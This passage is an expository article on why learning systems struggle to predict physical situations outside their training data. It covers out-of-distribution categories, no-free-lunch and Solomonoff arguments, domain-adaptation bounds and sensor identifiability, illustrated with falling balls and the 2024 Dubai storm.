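# Limits on what learning systems can anticipate about unseen physical situations

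## What makes a physical situation unseen

Machine learning means fitting computer programs to examples rather than writing their rules by hand. A growing number of these programs predict physical events, such as the path of a cup in a robot's gripper or the rain over a city in five days. Each is fitted to a finite record of sensor measurements or simulator output, but users often want predictions for conditions outside that record. How far to trust those predictions depends on what is new about the conditions, which can be unseen in several quite different ways.

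A learner is anything that maps past observations to predictions. Examples include a child who has watched many balls roll off tables and a neural network, which is a program with many adjustable numbers that a training procedure tunes until the outputs match the examples. Let x be a situation and y be what happens next. The learner receives pairs (x, y), forms a function f from them, and predicts f(x) for an x that was not in those pairs. When x is the state of a scene and y is its state a moment later, researchers call f a world model. Some world models also take an action as input and predict its effect.

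The training distribution is the probability of each kind of situation occurring in the learner's data. Its support is the set of situations that can occur in that data. If the training clips show a machine dropping balls from random heights between 1 and 5 centimetres, a drop from 3.7 centimetres is in the support even if no clip shows one, but a drop from a third-floor window is not. Interpolation is predicting what happens in a situation that lies between training examples. Extrapolation, in the ordinary sense, is predicting what happens in a case beyond their range from weaker or smaller cases of the same kind.

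Researchers call a test situation out-of-distribution (OOD) when the training distribution makes it very improbable or excludes it. The difference matters in practice because the learner has few examples of an improbable situation and none of an excluded one. *Contextures* (2025), a theoretical work on how networks learn representations, separates shifts that only change how often familiar situations occur from shifts that introduce situations the training distribution excludes.

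Where a learner has no examples, its predictions depend on its inductive bias, which is whatever makes it prefer one prediction over another when the data allow both. The bias can come from an equation that an engineer built in, or from a seemingly minor design choice, such as how much of the past the network receives. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) reports an example of the latter, using simulated planetary orbits and a transformer, the type of network behind most chatbots. Given a long run of past positions, the network fitted ellipses to the path, much as Kepler did. When it received only the last two, it arrived at a Newtonian model, in which the current forces determine the next step. Two positions are enough to show where a planet is and how fast it is moving, and Newtonian mechanics needs nothing more about its past. The paper also treats accurate prediction as necessary but not sufficient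 for a "world model", which is a stricter use of the term than most.

### Four kinds of unseen case

Suppose a machine drops a table-tennis ball from between 1 and 5 centimetres while a camera films it, and a learner has to predict the rest of each clip from its opening frames. *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (Kang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) gave video-generating networks roughly this task, using simulated balls.

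The mildest novelty is a new sample from familiar conditions, such as a ball dropped from 3.7 centimetres when the training clips include drops from 3.6 and 3.8. The learner only needs similar starting conditions to lead to similar outcomes. This is true for a ball in free fall, but not for one that lands on the edge of a step, where a fraction of a millimetre determines which way it goes.

A new combination consists of elements that each occurred in training, but never all in the same clip. Suppose the learner has seen table-tennis balls fall in still air and golf balls fall in front of a fan, and the test is a table-tennis ball in front of the fan. The golf balls fell almost straight, so a learner that treats the fan as irrelevant will be wrong. It needs to know which features act separately, such as the ball's colour and height, and which interact, such as its weight and the wind. Kang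 and colleagues tested new combinations using eight objects, with four in each video. They trained on 60 of the 70 possible groups and kept the other ten for testing.

In an out-of-range case, a quantity lies outside the range of values in training. For example, a learner might train on clips of a table-tennis ball falling a few centimetres, then have to predict its speed after a 10-metre fall from a window. Over a few centimetres, air resistance is at most about a hundredth of the ball's weight, so the rule v = √(2gh) fits the clips almost perfectly, where v is the speed, g the acceleration due to gravity and h the distance fallen. Because the rule ignores air resistance, it gives 14 metres per second for the 10-metre fall, while the ball actually reaches a little over 8. To predict this case, the learner would need the form of the law, including a term too small to notice in its data, or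 some reason to think that the form it has found still holds.

A changed mechanism is the hardest to spot because the scene may look the same. A ball dropped on the Moon takes about two and a half times as long to land as one dropped from the same height on Earth. Three sharp frames are enough to work out gravity, because h₁ − 2h₂ + h₃ = −gδ², where h₁, h₂ and h₃ are the ball's heights at three moments a short interval δ apart. But a learner whose clips all come from Earth has had no reason to treat g as a variable. It would need to know that g can differ and how to work out its current value. If the ball is instead filled with water, the change isn't visible in any frame until the ball hits something. Kang and colleagues tested neither change in their experiments. They held gravity constant and gave every ball the same density, so mass could be inferred from size.

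The label OOD does not distinguish these cases. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) make this criticism of research on systems that learn by acting in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*. They ask experimenters to state which component changed, such as the starting state, the way the sensors report it, or the dynamics that carry one state into the next. Good performance under one of these changes does not establish good performance under another. For the ball, an unusual height changes the starting state but not the rule from x to y, which statisticians call covariate shift, while lunar gravity changes the rule itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, warns that methods for covariate shift help only if the rule is stable. The inputs alone may not show whether it is.

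### Inside or outside depends on the description

One way to define "between training examples" exactly is to use geometry. Each example becomes a point in a space with one axis per measured number. The convex hull of the training set is the smallest convex shape that contains all the points, or equivalently the set of all their weighted averages. A new point inside the hull counts as interpolation and a point outside it counts as extrapolation, which is a broader use of "extrapolation" than the ordinary one.

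*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) showed that almost all prediction in high dimensions is extrapolation, if that means predicting at points outside the convex hull of the training data. For points drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions, as d grows, the chance that a new point falls inside the hull of N earlier ones goes to 1 if N exceeds 2^(d/2)/d, and to 0 if N is smaller. At d = 100 the threshold is about eleven trillion points, and a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 dimensions. On three standard image collections, the share of test images inside the training hull fell exponentially as more pixels were included. Replacing pixels with a trained network's internal features helped little. For ImageNet, a large photograph collection, the share of test images inside the hull fell from 90% with ten such features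 to 1% with thirty.

Suppose one training frame shows a ball high up, another shows it low down, and a test frame shows it halfway between. The test frame lies between the training frames in position, but not in pixels, because a weighted average of the two training images shows two faint balls instead of one solid ball in the middle. Adding other training frames does not fix this. If every pixel is either black or white, each frame is a corner of a high-dimensional cube, and no weighted average of other corners can equal it. A physically routine clip can therefore be outside the convex hull of the training data in pixels but inside it in position and velocity.

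Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, supported this objection with experiments on two of the same image collections. He used a second network to compress the activity of a network's last hidden layer, 128 numbers per image, and found that eight or even four numbers preserved the classification accuracy. In that smaller space, the great majority of test images fell inside the training hull. Balestriero and colleagues had anticipated part of this argument. They showed that data governed by a single underlying number can still fall outside the hull when they trace a curve that bends through many dimensions, as happens with the filmed ball. The two papers disagree about which space to measure in, but their practical conclusions are closer than their titles suggest. Bonnasse-Gahot found that closeness to training examples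 tracks accuracy better than membership of the hull does, and Balestriero and colleagues end by calling for a better geometrical definition.

A description with too few variables can make a changed mechanism look routine. If the description includes only position and velocity, a ball on the Moon starts from an ordinary state, because gravity is not among the variables. Describing situations by their pixels causes the opposite error, making routine clips look new. A useful description must include everything the outcome depends on, but a learner may be unable to tell what that is from the data it has seen.

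### A record for a city but not for a hemisphere

The storm that flooded Dubai on 16 April 2024 is a difficult case for all of these definitions. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*, compared it with the training data of two weather-forecasting networks, a reconstruction of past global weather. Rainfall averaged over a box of 100 by 100 kilometres around the city reached 60 millimetres in twelve hours, while the highest value for that box in the training data was 33 millimetres. Judged by local rainfall, the storm was therefore far outside the training range.

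Whether the storm counts as unseen depends on how it is described. The northward wind and the humidity at low altitude were each near the edge of their local range but within it. These values had not occurred together there before, and in combination they carried an unprecedented amount of moisture north. Compared with other storms across the Northern Hemisphere, however, this one was not exceptional. Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier, in *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*, report 144 millimetres in 24 hours at the Dubai Airport gauge. The hemisphere's 24-hour record, listed in the World Meteorological Organization's *Records of Weather and Climate Extremes* (2025), is 1,633.98 millimetres at Isla Mujeres in Mexico, more than eleven times as much.

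That comparison is not quite fair, since the Mexican rain came from a hurricane and the Dubai rain from an extratropical cyclone, a travelling low-pressure system common in the middle latitudes. Sun and colleagues therefore counted only extratropical cyclones between 20 and 50 degrees north. Many of those in the training data had brought at least as much rain as the Dubai storm. Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026) conclude more generally, in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, that an event unprecedented in one place may have many precedents in a global training sample.

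Whether the storm is out of range depends on the learner. It would be out of range for a learner that kept separate statistics for each city, but close to a new sample for one that applies what it learned about cyclones elsewhere, provided that coasts and mountains do not alter the storm too much. Sun and colleagues think one of the two networks managed this kind of transfer, which they call translocation.

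### Three reasons for a wrong prediction

A learner may get an unseen case wrong because its data did not determine the answer. Clips of short drops cannot distinguish a law with air resistance from a law without it if the difference is smaller than the camera can resolve, and no clip of a falling ball shows whether there is water inside. *Towards Understanding Extrapolation* (Kong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) states formally that prediction outside the support of the data is ill-posed without an assumption about how the new case relates to the old ones. The paper illustrates a workable assumption with a person who has only seen cows in pastures but still recognises one on a beach, because only the background has changed.

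Another possibility is that the data determined the answer, or nearly did, but the learner used them badly. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) describes a transformer that predicted the paths of planets accurately. When it was trained further to output the force on a planet, the forces implied a nonsensical law of gravitation that differed for each slice of the data. *From Kepler to Newton* obtained a Newtonian model from simulated orbits by shortening the network's input, which suggests that the fault lay in the design rather than the data. Rare events are hard to assign to either explanation, because a handful of examples may be enough in principle, while a particular training procedure gives them so little weight that they hardly affect the result.

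The outcome may also depend on differences in the starting state that are too small to measure. This is true of the ball on the edge of the step, and it is common in chaotic systems such as the atmosphere. For the Dubai storm, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts ran its physics-based model many times from slightly different starting states. Magnusson and colleagues report that even on the day itself, and with the equations of motion built into the model, the runs ranged from 20 to almost 200 millimetres of rain for the grid box that includes Dubai.

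Missing information limits every learner that has the same record and makes no further assumptions, and sensitivity limits every learner that has the same instruments. A better algorithm can't remove either limit. Poor use of the data is a flaw in a particular system, and another design may not have it.

The error alone rarely shows which reason applies. Many weather networks are deterministic, meaning they output a single value instead of a range of possibilities. *Beyond the record* (2026) points out that we should expect such networks to fall short on record-breaking events whether or not they can extrapolate. Suppose the measured conditions make 20 and 200 millimetres of rain equally likely. Training that penalises the square of the error pushes the network towards the average, 110. If 200 millimetres then falls, the forecast is 90 too low, although the network may have learned everything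 it could from the data.

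## Why finite data do not settle what happens elsewhere

No finite record determines what happens outside it, and it takes only a few steps to show this. Suppose someone drops a table-tennis ball from 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 centimetres and measures its landing speed each time. The rule that ignores air resistance, v = √(2gh), fits all five measurements. So does

v = √(2gh) + c(h − 1)(h − 2)(h − 3)(h − 4)(h − 5)

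for any number c, with h in centimetres in the added term, because that term is zero at each of the five heights. Many laws therefore fit the same record.

These laws disagree at other heights. If c is about −6 × 10⁻¹⁵, the predicted speed after a 10-metre fall drops from 14 metres per second to 8, while predictions between 1 and 5 centimetres change by less than a trillionth of a metre per second. Other values of c give any other speed at 10 metres. All these laws fit the record equally well, so anyone who predicts the speed after a 10-metre fall must be relying on something besides the record. Dismissing the longer formula as contrived, as most people would, is a judgement about which laws are plausible, and none of the five measurements supports it.

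More measurements between 1 and 5 centimetres would rule out some of the alternatives but never all of them, since a law can match √(2gh) exactly up to 5 centimetres and depart from it beyond that. *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (2026) proves a general version of this for yes-or-no questions. A learner can fail even if its training data cover infinitely many situations, if the test depends on situations outside them. However, if every possible situation has some chance of appearing in training, any difference between two laws will eventually appear in the data.

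The Scottish philosopher David Hume raised the underlying problem in the eighteenth century. Henderson introduces it in *The Problem of Induction* with an example about bread. Bread of a certain appearance has always been nourishing, so we expect the next similar piece to be nourishing too. Hume asked what justifies such expectations. Logic alone can't justify them, because a loaf could look the same and fail to nourish without contradiction. Their past success can't either, because inferring that they will come true again from the fact that they usually have assumes what it is supposed to prove.

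In 1954 the American philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that even if we knew past patterns would continue, we would still have to decide which ones. He called an object "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but the two patterns lead to different predictions about emeralds first examined after that date. The date in its definition is not a good reason to reject "grue", because which pattern looks simpler depends on the language used to describe it. Someone who grew up with the words "grue" and "bleen", its counterpart with the colours swapped, would need a date to define "green".

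### Averaging over every possible law

In the 1990s David Wolpert gave this kind of scepticism a mathematical form with his no-free-lunch theorems. Suppose, for example, that a ball is dropped over a tray, and each drop has three yes-or-no features: whether the ball is heavy, whether a fan is on and whether the tray is large. That makes eight kinds of drop, and in each kind the ball either lands in the tray or misses. A learner has seen five of the eight kinds, and the ball landed in the tray every time.

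Each of the three unseen kinds could land or miss, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways to complete the record. A learner that follows the pattern predicts three landings. It gets all three right in one of the eight completions, two in three of them, one in another three, and none in the last. The average is (3 + 6 + 3 + 0)/8 = 1.5 correct guesses. A learner that predicts three misses, or any mixture of landings and misses, gets the same average, as does one that guesses by flipping a coin.

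The theorem extends this to any finite set of inputs with two possible outcomes. A learner is given a record that omits at least one input, and its error rate is the share of omitted inputs for which it guesses the wrong outcome. For any such record, every learner's expected error rate is exactly 1/2 when averaged with equal weight over all functions from inputs to outcomes. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) also covers the version in which the outcomes are partly random.

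Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. By his measure, cross-validation, the standard practice of holding back part of the data and choosing the method that predicts it best, is no more justified than choosing the method that predicts it worst.

Depending on the scoring rule, some learners can do better than others without gaining anything from the data. For example, if the outcome is a number between 0 and 1, all values are equally likely, and the penalty is the square of the error, then always guessing 0.5 gives an average penalty of 1/12, while always guessing 0 gives 1/3.

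The more important premise is the equal weighting. In the tray example, after five landings in five drops, the ball still misses in half of the eight completions for any given unseen kind of drop. In a larger example, the probability would still be one half after five hundred landings. Giving every function equal weight therefore means assuming that observed cases are irrelevant to unobserved ones. Sterkenburg and Grünwald recount this objection and Wolpert's reply that anyone who prefers a different weighting has to justify it. They answer that he never justified his own, and that it is unclear what a probability distribution over possible worlds would mean.

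A weaker theorem holds without any weighting. Every rule that makes predictions from data alone does badly in some situation where another rule does well. In the tray example, the truth for the three unseen kinds could be the opposite of whatever the learner guesses. The learner would then get all three wrong, while a rule that always predicts those opposite outcomes would get them right. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) describes the general relationship as one of alignment, in which a learner's performance outside its training set depends on how closely its guesses match the probabilities of the possible functions, given the data.

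A learner does not need an assumption that holds everywhere. Hume wrote as though all inductive reasoning depended on a single principle, that nature is uniform. Sterkenburg and Grünwald draw on philosophers who think this was a mistake: every inference needs some assumption, but different inferences can use different ones. To predict a 10-metre fall, an engineer needs to know how air resistance works, not whether nature is uniform in general. People can at least check a specific assumption like the engineer's, though the evidence for it will rest on further assumptions, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald do not claim to have ended that regress.

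### How far a preference for simple laws helps

A common reply to the no-free-lunch theorems is that the real world is much more orderly than an equal weighting implies. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) make this precise in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest program that outputs them in a fixed programming language. Fewer than two in a million strings of a given length have a program at least 20 bits shorter than the string. A typical world under equal weighting therefore has no pattern for a learner to find.

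Real data tend to have more structure than random data. Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the correct answers in a range of data sets. Even with the network counted as part of the compressed file, most of the answers took up much less space than random ones would. They also rearranged tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays, into images with one pixel for each column. Networks designed for photographs still learned to predict the answers, even though neighbouring pixels had no meaningful relationship. Goldblum and colleagues attribute almost all of this success to a general preference for simple solutions. They also found that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, gave exponentially lower probability to number sequences that needed longer formulas.

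The no-free-lunch theorems weight all possible problems equally, which is a poor description of the problems people actually work on, but it does not follow that the simplest rule is right outside the training range. Goldblum and colleagues distinguish the problems these theorems concern from failures on out-of-distribution cases. The guarantee they use assumes that test cases come from the same distribution as the training cases. For a learned rule with a 1,000-bit description and 100,000 training examples, it puts the error rate on new cases at most about 6 percentage points above the training error, with 95% confidence. If the training drops were from heights between 1 and 5 centimetres, the guarantee applies to another drop from that range, but not to one from a window.

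Preferring simpler formulas leads to a wrong prediction for the table-tennis ball. The formula without air resistance is shorter than the one with it, so a learner with this preference that has seen only short drops will choose it and overestimate the ball's speed after a 10-metre fall.

Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, is the most complete formal version of a preference for simple laws. It gives every program that could have produced the observations so far a weight of 2^(−L), where L is the program's length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. Programs that contradict a new observation drop out. The probability of the next observation is the share of the remaining weight held by programs that predict it.

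This limits how many mistakes the predictor can make. Suppose a program of K bits generates the entire sequence of observations, written as ones and zeros. That program never drops out, so the remaining weight never falls below 2^(−K). Whenever the predictor gives the correct next bit a probability of one half or less, at least half of the remaining weight drops out. The total weight starts at no more than 1, so this can happen at most K times, however long the sequence. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives bounds of this kind for any environment that a computer could simulate. When the environment involves chance, the predictor is compared with one that knows the true probabilities. According to *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, the Kolmogorov complexity of the true distribution limits the total squared difference between their predictions.

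The guarantee limits how many errors occur along the observed sequence, but not when they occur. Suppose a 500-bit program generates the heights and speeds, including the effect of air resistance, for a million short drops followed by one from a window. If a 300-bit program without air resistance fits the first million drops, it has 2^200 times as much weight as the longer program, and the prediction for the window drop will be badly wrong. That drop then rules out the shorter program, and predictions improve. The bound of 500 errors still holds, but it does not ensure that the first prediction for the window is right. The bound also does not cover drops that the experimenter could have made but never did.

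Program length also depends on the programming language, or, in Solomonoff's terms, on the reference machine that runs the programs. This is Goodman's problem again, since a machine with "grue" built in would give shorter programs to grue-like laws. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that changing the machine changes the error bound only by a constant. That constant is roughly the length of a program that translates one machine's language into the other's. It doesn't matter in the long run, but it can be larger than a particular learner's whole record.

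The other difficulty is that no algorithm can compute Solomonoff's predictions exactly. Approximations exist, but *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) shows that no computable approximation keeps the long-run convergence that makes the choice of machine seem harmless. A defender of the theory therefore can't use convergence to answer the objection about the choice of machine and approximation to answer the objection about computability. Any computable predictor that always names the next bit is wrong about every bit of the sequence formed by reversing each of its predictions. That sequence is itself computable, so another program predicts it perfectly.

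### Measuring the distance to new conditions

Before people use a system in new conditions, they want to know how much worse it will do there. Researchers call this problem domain adaptation. The learner has cases with known outcomes, called labelled cases, from a source domain and must make predictions in a target domain. It may also have unlabelled target cases, such as the heights of some drops without their results.

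Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the best-known bound for yes-or-no predictions. It applies to any hypothesis h, or prediction rule, from a set H that the learner can choose from:

target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½d + λ

The source error is how often h is wrong under the old conditions, which the labelled data show. The divergence d measures how much the two sets of conditions differ in ways that rules in H can detect. Half of d is the largest gap, over all pairs of rules in H, between how often the two rules disagree on source cases and how often they disagree on target cases. Unlabelled samples are enough to estimate d, but using them adds a term to the bound that shrinks as the samples grow. If a classifier of the right kind can easily tell source cases from target cases, d is large.

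The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of source and target errors that any single rule in H achieves. If λ is large, no rule in H has low error on both, so there is little point in looking for one in the source data.

The bound guarantees very little about out-of-range cases. Suppose each rule in H predicts that a cup survives falls below some height, and the training falls are all between 1 and 5 centimetres. The rules "below 6 centimetres" and "below 20 metres" give the same predictions for all of those falls but opposite predictions for a fall of 10 metres. Then ½d is 1, and the bound guarantees only that the error rate is at most 100%.

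A changed mechanism causes the opposite problem. Suppose a learner knows only the height of each drop and has to predict whether the ball will land within 0.105 seconds. Every ball dropped from between 1 and 5 centimetres lands in time on Earth, but none does on the Moon. If the heights follow the same distribution in both places, d is zero, yet the rule "always yes" is always right on Earth and always wrong on the Moon. The whole difference is in λ, which is 1 here because the error rates of any rule based on height alone add up to 1 across the two worlds. The learner could not discover this from any number of lunar heights, but could from a single timed drop on the Moon. Since λ includes the error on target cases, the learner cannot estimate it without knowing some of their outcomes.

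*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that a cleverer algorithm could not get around this. The proof covers any learner that receives labelled source cases and unlabelled target cases, under combinations of three assumptions: that d is small, that λ is small, and that the rule from situation to outcome stays the same, which is called covariate shift. A small d and a small λ together guarantee success, but covariate shift combined with only one of them does not, even though much of the work on domain adaptation relies on covariate shift.

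The proof uses points spaced evenly along a line. The source cases are all at odd-numbered points and have the outcome 0, while the target cases are all at even-numbered points. Because the two sets are interleaved, simple rules that divide the line at one place can hardly separate them, and d is tiny. There are two possible worlds, one in which every even point has the outcome 0 and one in which every even point has the outcome 1. Covariate shift holds in both, because no point has two different outcomes. The learner receives the same data in both, so whatever it predicts, its error rates in the two worlds add up to 1, and in at least one of them it does no better than a coin flip. A similar construction covers the case where λ is small but d is not.

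A popular method gives more weight to the training cases that most resemble the target cases. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues constructed two problems that look the same to the learner. Reweighting reduces the error from 100% to nearly zero in one, and raises it from zero to nearly 100% in the other. This is a worst-case result, and real problems are rarely so unfavourable to a learner, but it shows that unlabelled data from new conditions cannot replace an assumption about what happens there.

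Unlabelled target data are still useful if other assumptions hold. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples*, Ben-David and Urner found settings in which such data provably reduce the number of labelled source cases a learner needs. But even under very strong assumptions about how the two domains are related, the total number of cases required grew without limit as the number of possible inputs increased.

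### Assumptions that permit extrapolation

More recent theoretical work examines what a learner must assume to extrapolate. *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (2026) uses a measure called extrapolation uncertainty, which is the worst error at a given distance outside the training support among all models in a class that are perfect on that support. For the ball, if every value of c is allowed, this uncertainty has no limit. If the only allowed laws have the form v = a√h, one drop fixes a, and the uncertainty is zero at every distance. But the true law includes air resistance, so it isn't in that class. Narrowing the class makes the models agree, but it also makes the class more likely to exclude the true law.

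Assuming that the law is very smooth can narrow the possibilities. *Into the danger zone* (Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang, 2026) studies holomorphic functions, which can be described by a convergent power series around every point. Exact values over any interval, however short, determine such a function everywhere it remains holomorphic. With imperfect measurements, extending the function beyond the interval is unreliable unless the learner also assumes a limit on how large it can get, as Adcock and colleagues do.

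They show how far such a learner can go. Let each input range from −1 to 1 in training and from −ω to ω in testing. The error outside the training range then falls roughly in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of training examples and logarithmic factors and noise are left aside, if

((ω + √(ω² − 1))³ − 1) × B < ε

and the influence of successive inputs dies away quickly enough. Roughly speaking, B measures how strongly the function depends on its inputs, and ε is an allowance for how far it stays well behaved. Going 25% beyond the training range requires 7B to be less than ε. Going 100% beyond it requires about 51B to be less than ε. Slower rates of improvement permit a longer reach.

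This is a stronger guarantee than bounds that add a penalty for the distance between training and test conditions, because no amount of data reduces that penalty. It also fits the paper's experiments, in which networks that learned to estimate the weight of an aircraft wing or solve equations of fluid flow kept improving on shifted inputs as the training set grew, though more slowly than on familiar ones.

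Many physical processes are holomorphic in this sense, but the breaking of a cup that survives every fall up to some height and shatters in any higher fall is not. A steep but smooth change would qualify, but it would leave so little allowance that the theorem would support almost no extrapolation past it. A learner with data from only one side of the change cannot tell which of these cases it faces.

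Noise can sometimes help with predictions outside the tested range. Suppose the machine that drops the balls is slightly inaccurate, so that a setting of 5 centimetres sometimes gives a drop of 5.3. The speeds recorded at that setting then contain evidence about heights just beyond the nominal range. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) requires this kind of noise, which enters before the law acts, and uses it to predict new combinations of inputs from data in which only one input varied at a time. If the inaccuracy is in the speedometer instead, the spread of readings gives no evidence about higher drops.

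Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, makes an assumption about tails instead. For a wide range of distributions, the values above a high enough threshold approximately follow one family of curves, so moderately large values are evidence about larger ones. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) applies the theory to predictions far from the training data. It attributes the failures of flexible models there to how little they assume. The approach works only if the tail keeps the same form beyond the observed data. Rainfall records from ordinary storms may not predict hurricane rainfall well, because hurricanes produce rain in a different way.

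*Learning to Extrapolate to New Tasks* (2026) assumes that familiar changes can be applied to new starting points. It calls a new task reachable in one step if applying a change seen in training to a known task produces it. For example, a learner trained to predict falls under gravity of between 4 and 10 metres per second squared has seen the effect of adding 6 to 4, and could try adding 6 to 10 to predict falls at 16. The training data do not determine whether the second step has the same effect as the first. In a vacuum, a learner that tracks the square of the landing speed would be right, because that quantity rises by the same amount each time. One that tracks the landing speed itself would overestimate it, because the second step adds less speed than the first.

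## What limited sensors leave undetermined

The arguments so far apply even to exact measurements. Real sensors give noisy readings over a limited range, miss some of the variables that matter, and record the starting state only approximately. More data can fill some of the resulting gaps but not others.

A quantity is identifiable from a type of observation if any two different values of it would give the possible observations different probabilities. For example, when a tennis ball falls through still air, its downward acceleration is, to a good approximation, g − kv², where v is its speed and k = ρCA/2m. Here ρ is the density of the air, C is a drag coefficient that depends on the ball's shape and surface, A is the ball's cross-sectional area and m is its mass. A ball of the same size with twice the mass and twice the drag coefficient has the same k, so it falls in the same way. Someone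 with a perfect camera and unlimited film could therefore work out k, but not m and C separately. Statisticians call this structural non-identifiability. Weighing the ball as well would make it possible to determine both.

The value of k itself is identifiable, because any two values produce different paths. But over a short drop, the paths may differ by less than the camera can resolve. This problem is called practical non-identifiability, and enough data can overcome it.

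### Detecting air resistance in a short drop

A tennis ball weighs about 58 grams and is 6.7 centimetres across. If its drag coefficient is 0.5 and the air has a density of 1.2 kilograms per cubic metre, then k, the deceleration from drag divided by the square of the speed, is about 0.018 per metre. In a vacuum, the ball falls h = 0.2 metres in 0.2 seconds and reaches about 2 metres per second. In air, it falls about kh²/3, or 0.243 millimetres, less in the same time.

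Suppose the camera's position readings have a random error of 1 millimetre, and the experimenter takes one reading at the end of each drop, knowing gravity and the timing exactly. The average of N readings then has a standard error of 1/√N millimetres. The experimenter needs about 68 drops for the effect of drag to equal two standard errors, a common threshold for claiming an effect. A better analysis of the readings would not help much, because the Cramér–Rao bound, a theorem in statistics, limits how precise any unbiased estimate can be. The bound depends on the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the probabilities of the readings change when the unknown quantity changes. Quinn, Abbott and colleagues (2021), in *Information geometry of multiparameter models*, describe the bound as a limit on telling two nearby models apart.

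Detecting drag takes far less data than determining its form. Suppose a linear law, with drag proportional to speed instead of its square, is adjusted to give the same 0.243-millimetre shortfall at the end of the drop. It then differs from the quadratic law by at most 0.026 millimetres, three-quarters of the way through the fall time. Telling the two apart takes about 6,100 readings at that moment, or about 11,500 in total if the experimenter also has to measure the final shortfall. For a fall from 100 metres, the linear law predicts a speed of about 43 metres per second and the quadratic law about 23.

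These figures assume that the experimenter knows the downward pull on the ball. Otherwise, a slightly weaker pull can look like drag. Drag reduces the distance fallen by only 0.12%, while gravity varies by about 0.5% between the equator and the poles. Buoyancy, which the calculation left out, cancels about 0.3% of the ball's weight. Readings at different times can separate the two effects, because the distance lost to a weaker pull grows with the square of the time and the distance lost to drag grows with its fourth power. Even with the best choice of times, detecting drag without knowing the pull takes about 2,300 drops instead of 68. If the experimenter instead trusts a wrong value for the pull, more drops only increase confidence in the wrong amount of drag.

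Dropping the ball from higher up helps much more than repeating the measurement. The shortfall grows with the square of the height, so from 1 metre it is about 6 millimetres, which is large enough to detect in a single reading. About ten readings are then enough to distinguish the linear law from the quadratic one, instead of the 6,100 needed for the shorter drop. The narrow range of heights was a bigger obstacle than the camera, but a learner given a fixed archive of clips cannot choose a greater height.

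### When noise hides the true formula

The tennis-ball calculation compares laws that someone has already written down. A learner that has to find the formula itself must consider many more candidates. *Fundamental limits to learning closed-form mathematical models from data* (Fajardo-Fontiveros, Reichardt and colleagues, 2022) examines when a learner can find the true formula from noisy data. The researchers took formulas with two inputs, drew 25 to 400 data points with input values chosen at random between −2 and 2, and added random noise to the outputs. A program searched possible formulas for the one with the shortest description length, meaning the amount of information needed to write down both the formula and the data's departures from it. Formulas took less information to write down if they used operations in the proportions found in a collection of existing equations. The researchers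 counted the true formula as learnable from a data set if no other formula gave a shorter description.

At low noise the true formula always won. As the noise increased, other formulas began to win on some of the data sets, and eventually a trivial one, such as a constant, gave the shortest description. In an example with 100 points, the true formula first lost at a noise level of about 0.6, and above 2 it lost on virtually every data set. The researchers estimated the transition by finding the noise level s at which the constant and the true formula have equal description lengths. For larger data sets, this is approximately

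s = √(VN / (2Δ + (p − 1) ln N))

where V is the variance of the true formula's output over the sampled range, N is the number of points and p is the number of adjustable parameters in the true formula. Δ is how much more information it takes to write down the true formula than the constant, in units of about 1.44 bits. If V is 1, p is 3 and Δ is 10, the limit is about 1.9 for 100 points and 3.5 for 400. These values are upper bounds, because some other formula may overtake the true one before the constant does.

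According to *Fundamental limits to learning mathematical models from data*, a summary from ICREA, where one of the researchers is a professor, no algorithm can find the true model in some noisy situations. This is correct for a fixed data set and fixed assumptions about which formulas are plausible. But the amount of noise at which the true model can still be found rises roughly with the square root of N, so enough data can overcome any finite amount of noise. Background knowledge also changes the limit. An engineer who already expects quadratic drag effectively starts with a smaller Δ and needs fewer measurements.

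The researchers also tested predictions on new points from the same range of inputs. At low noise, the selected formula's prediction error was no larger than the noise, which is the best possible result. The same was true at high noise, even though the formula was wrong, because its own error was small compared with the noise. Predictions were clearly worse only around the transition. Neural networks did as well at high noise, but at low noise their error stopped falling because they interpolated imperfectly between the training points. The formula search did better with the same data, so this is a weakness of those networks.

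When measurements are noisy, good predictions are no evidence that a formula will work outside the observed range. For example, a law that ignores air resistance can predict short drops of the table-tennis ball well and still fail on a long one.

### Why simple laws work within a range

Scientists often make accurate predictions with models whose parameters they cannot pin down. *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond* (Transtrum, Machta and colleagues, 2015) reviews research on such models, which it calls sloppy. Its basic example is a sum of decaying quantities. For instance, a detector might record only the total remaining of two radioactive substances that start in equal amounts. Changing their decay rates from 1 per hour each to 0.9 and 1.1 never changes the total by more than 0.3% of the starting amount. A rise in one rate can offset a fall in the other, so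 the data constrain the sum of the rates well but their difference hardly at all. The difference still matters for some predictions. After ten hours, when little of either substance is left, the unequal pair leaves 54% more than the equal pair.

The Fisher information matrix makes this idea precise. For measurements y with the same noise σ, its entry for parameters θᵢ and θⱼ is
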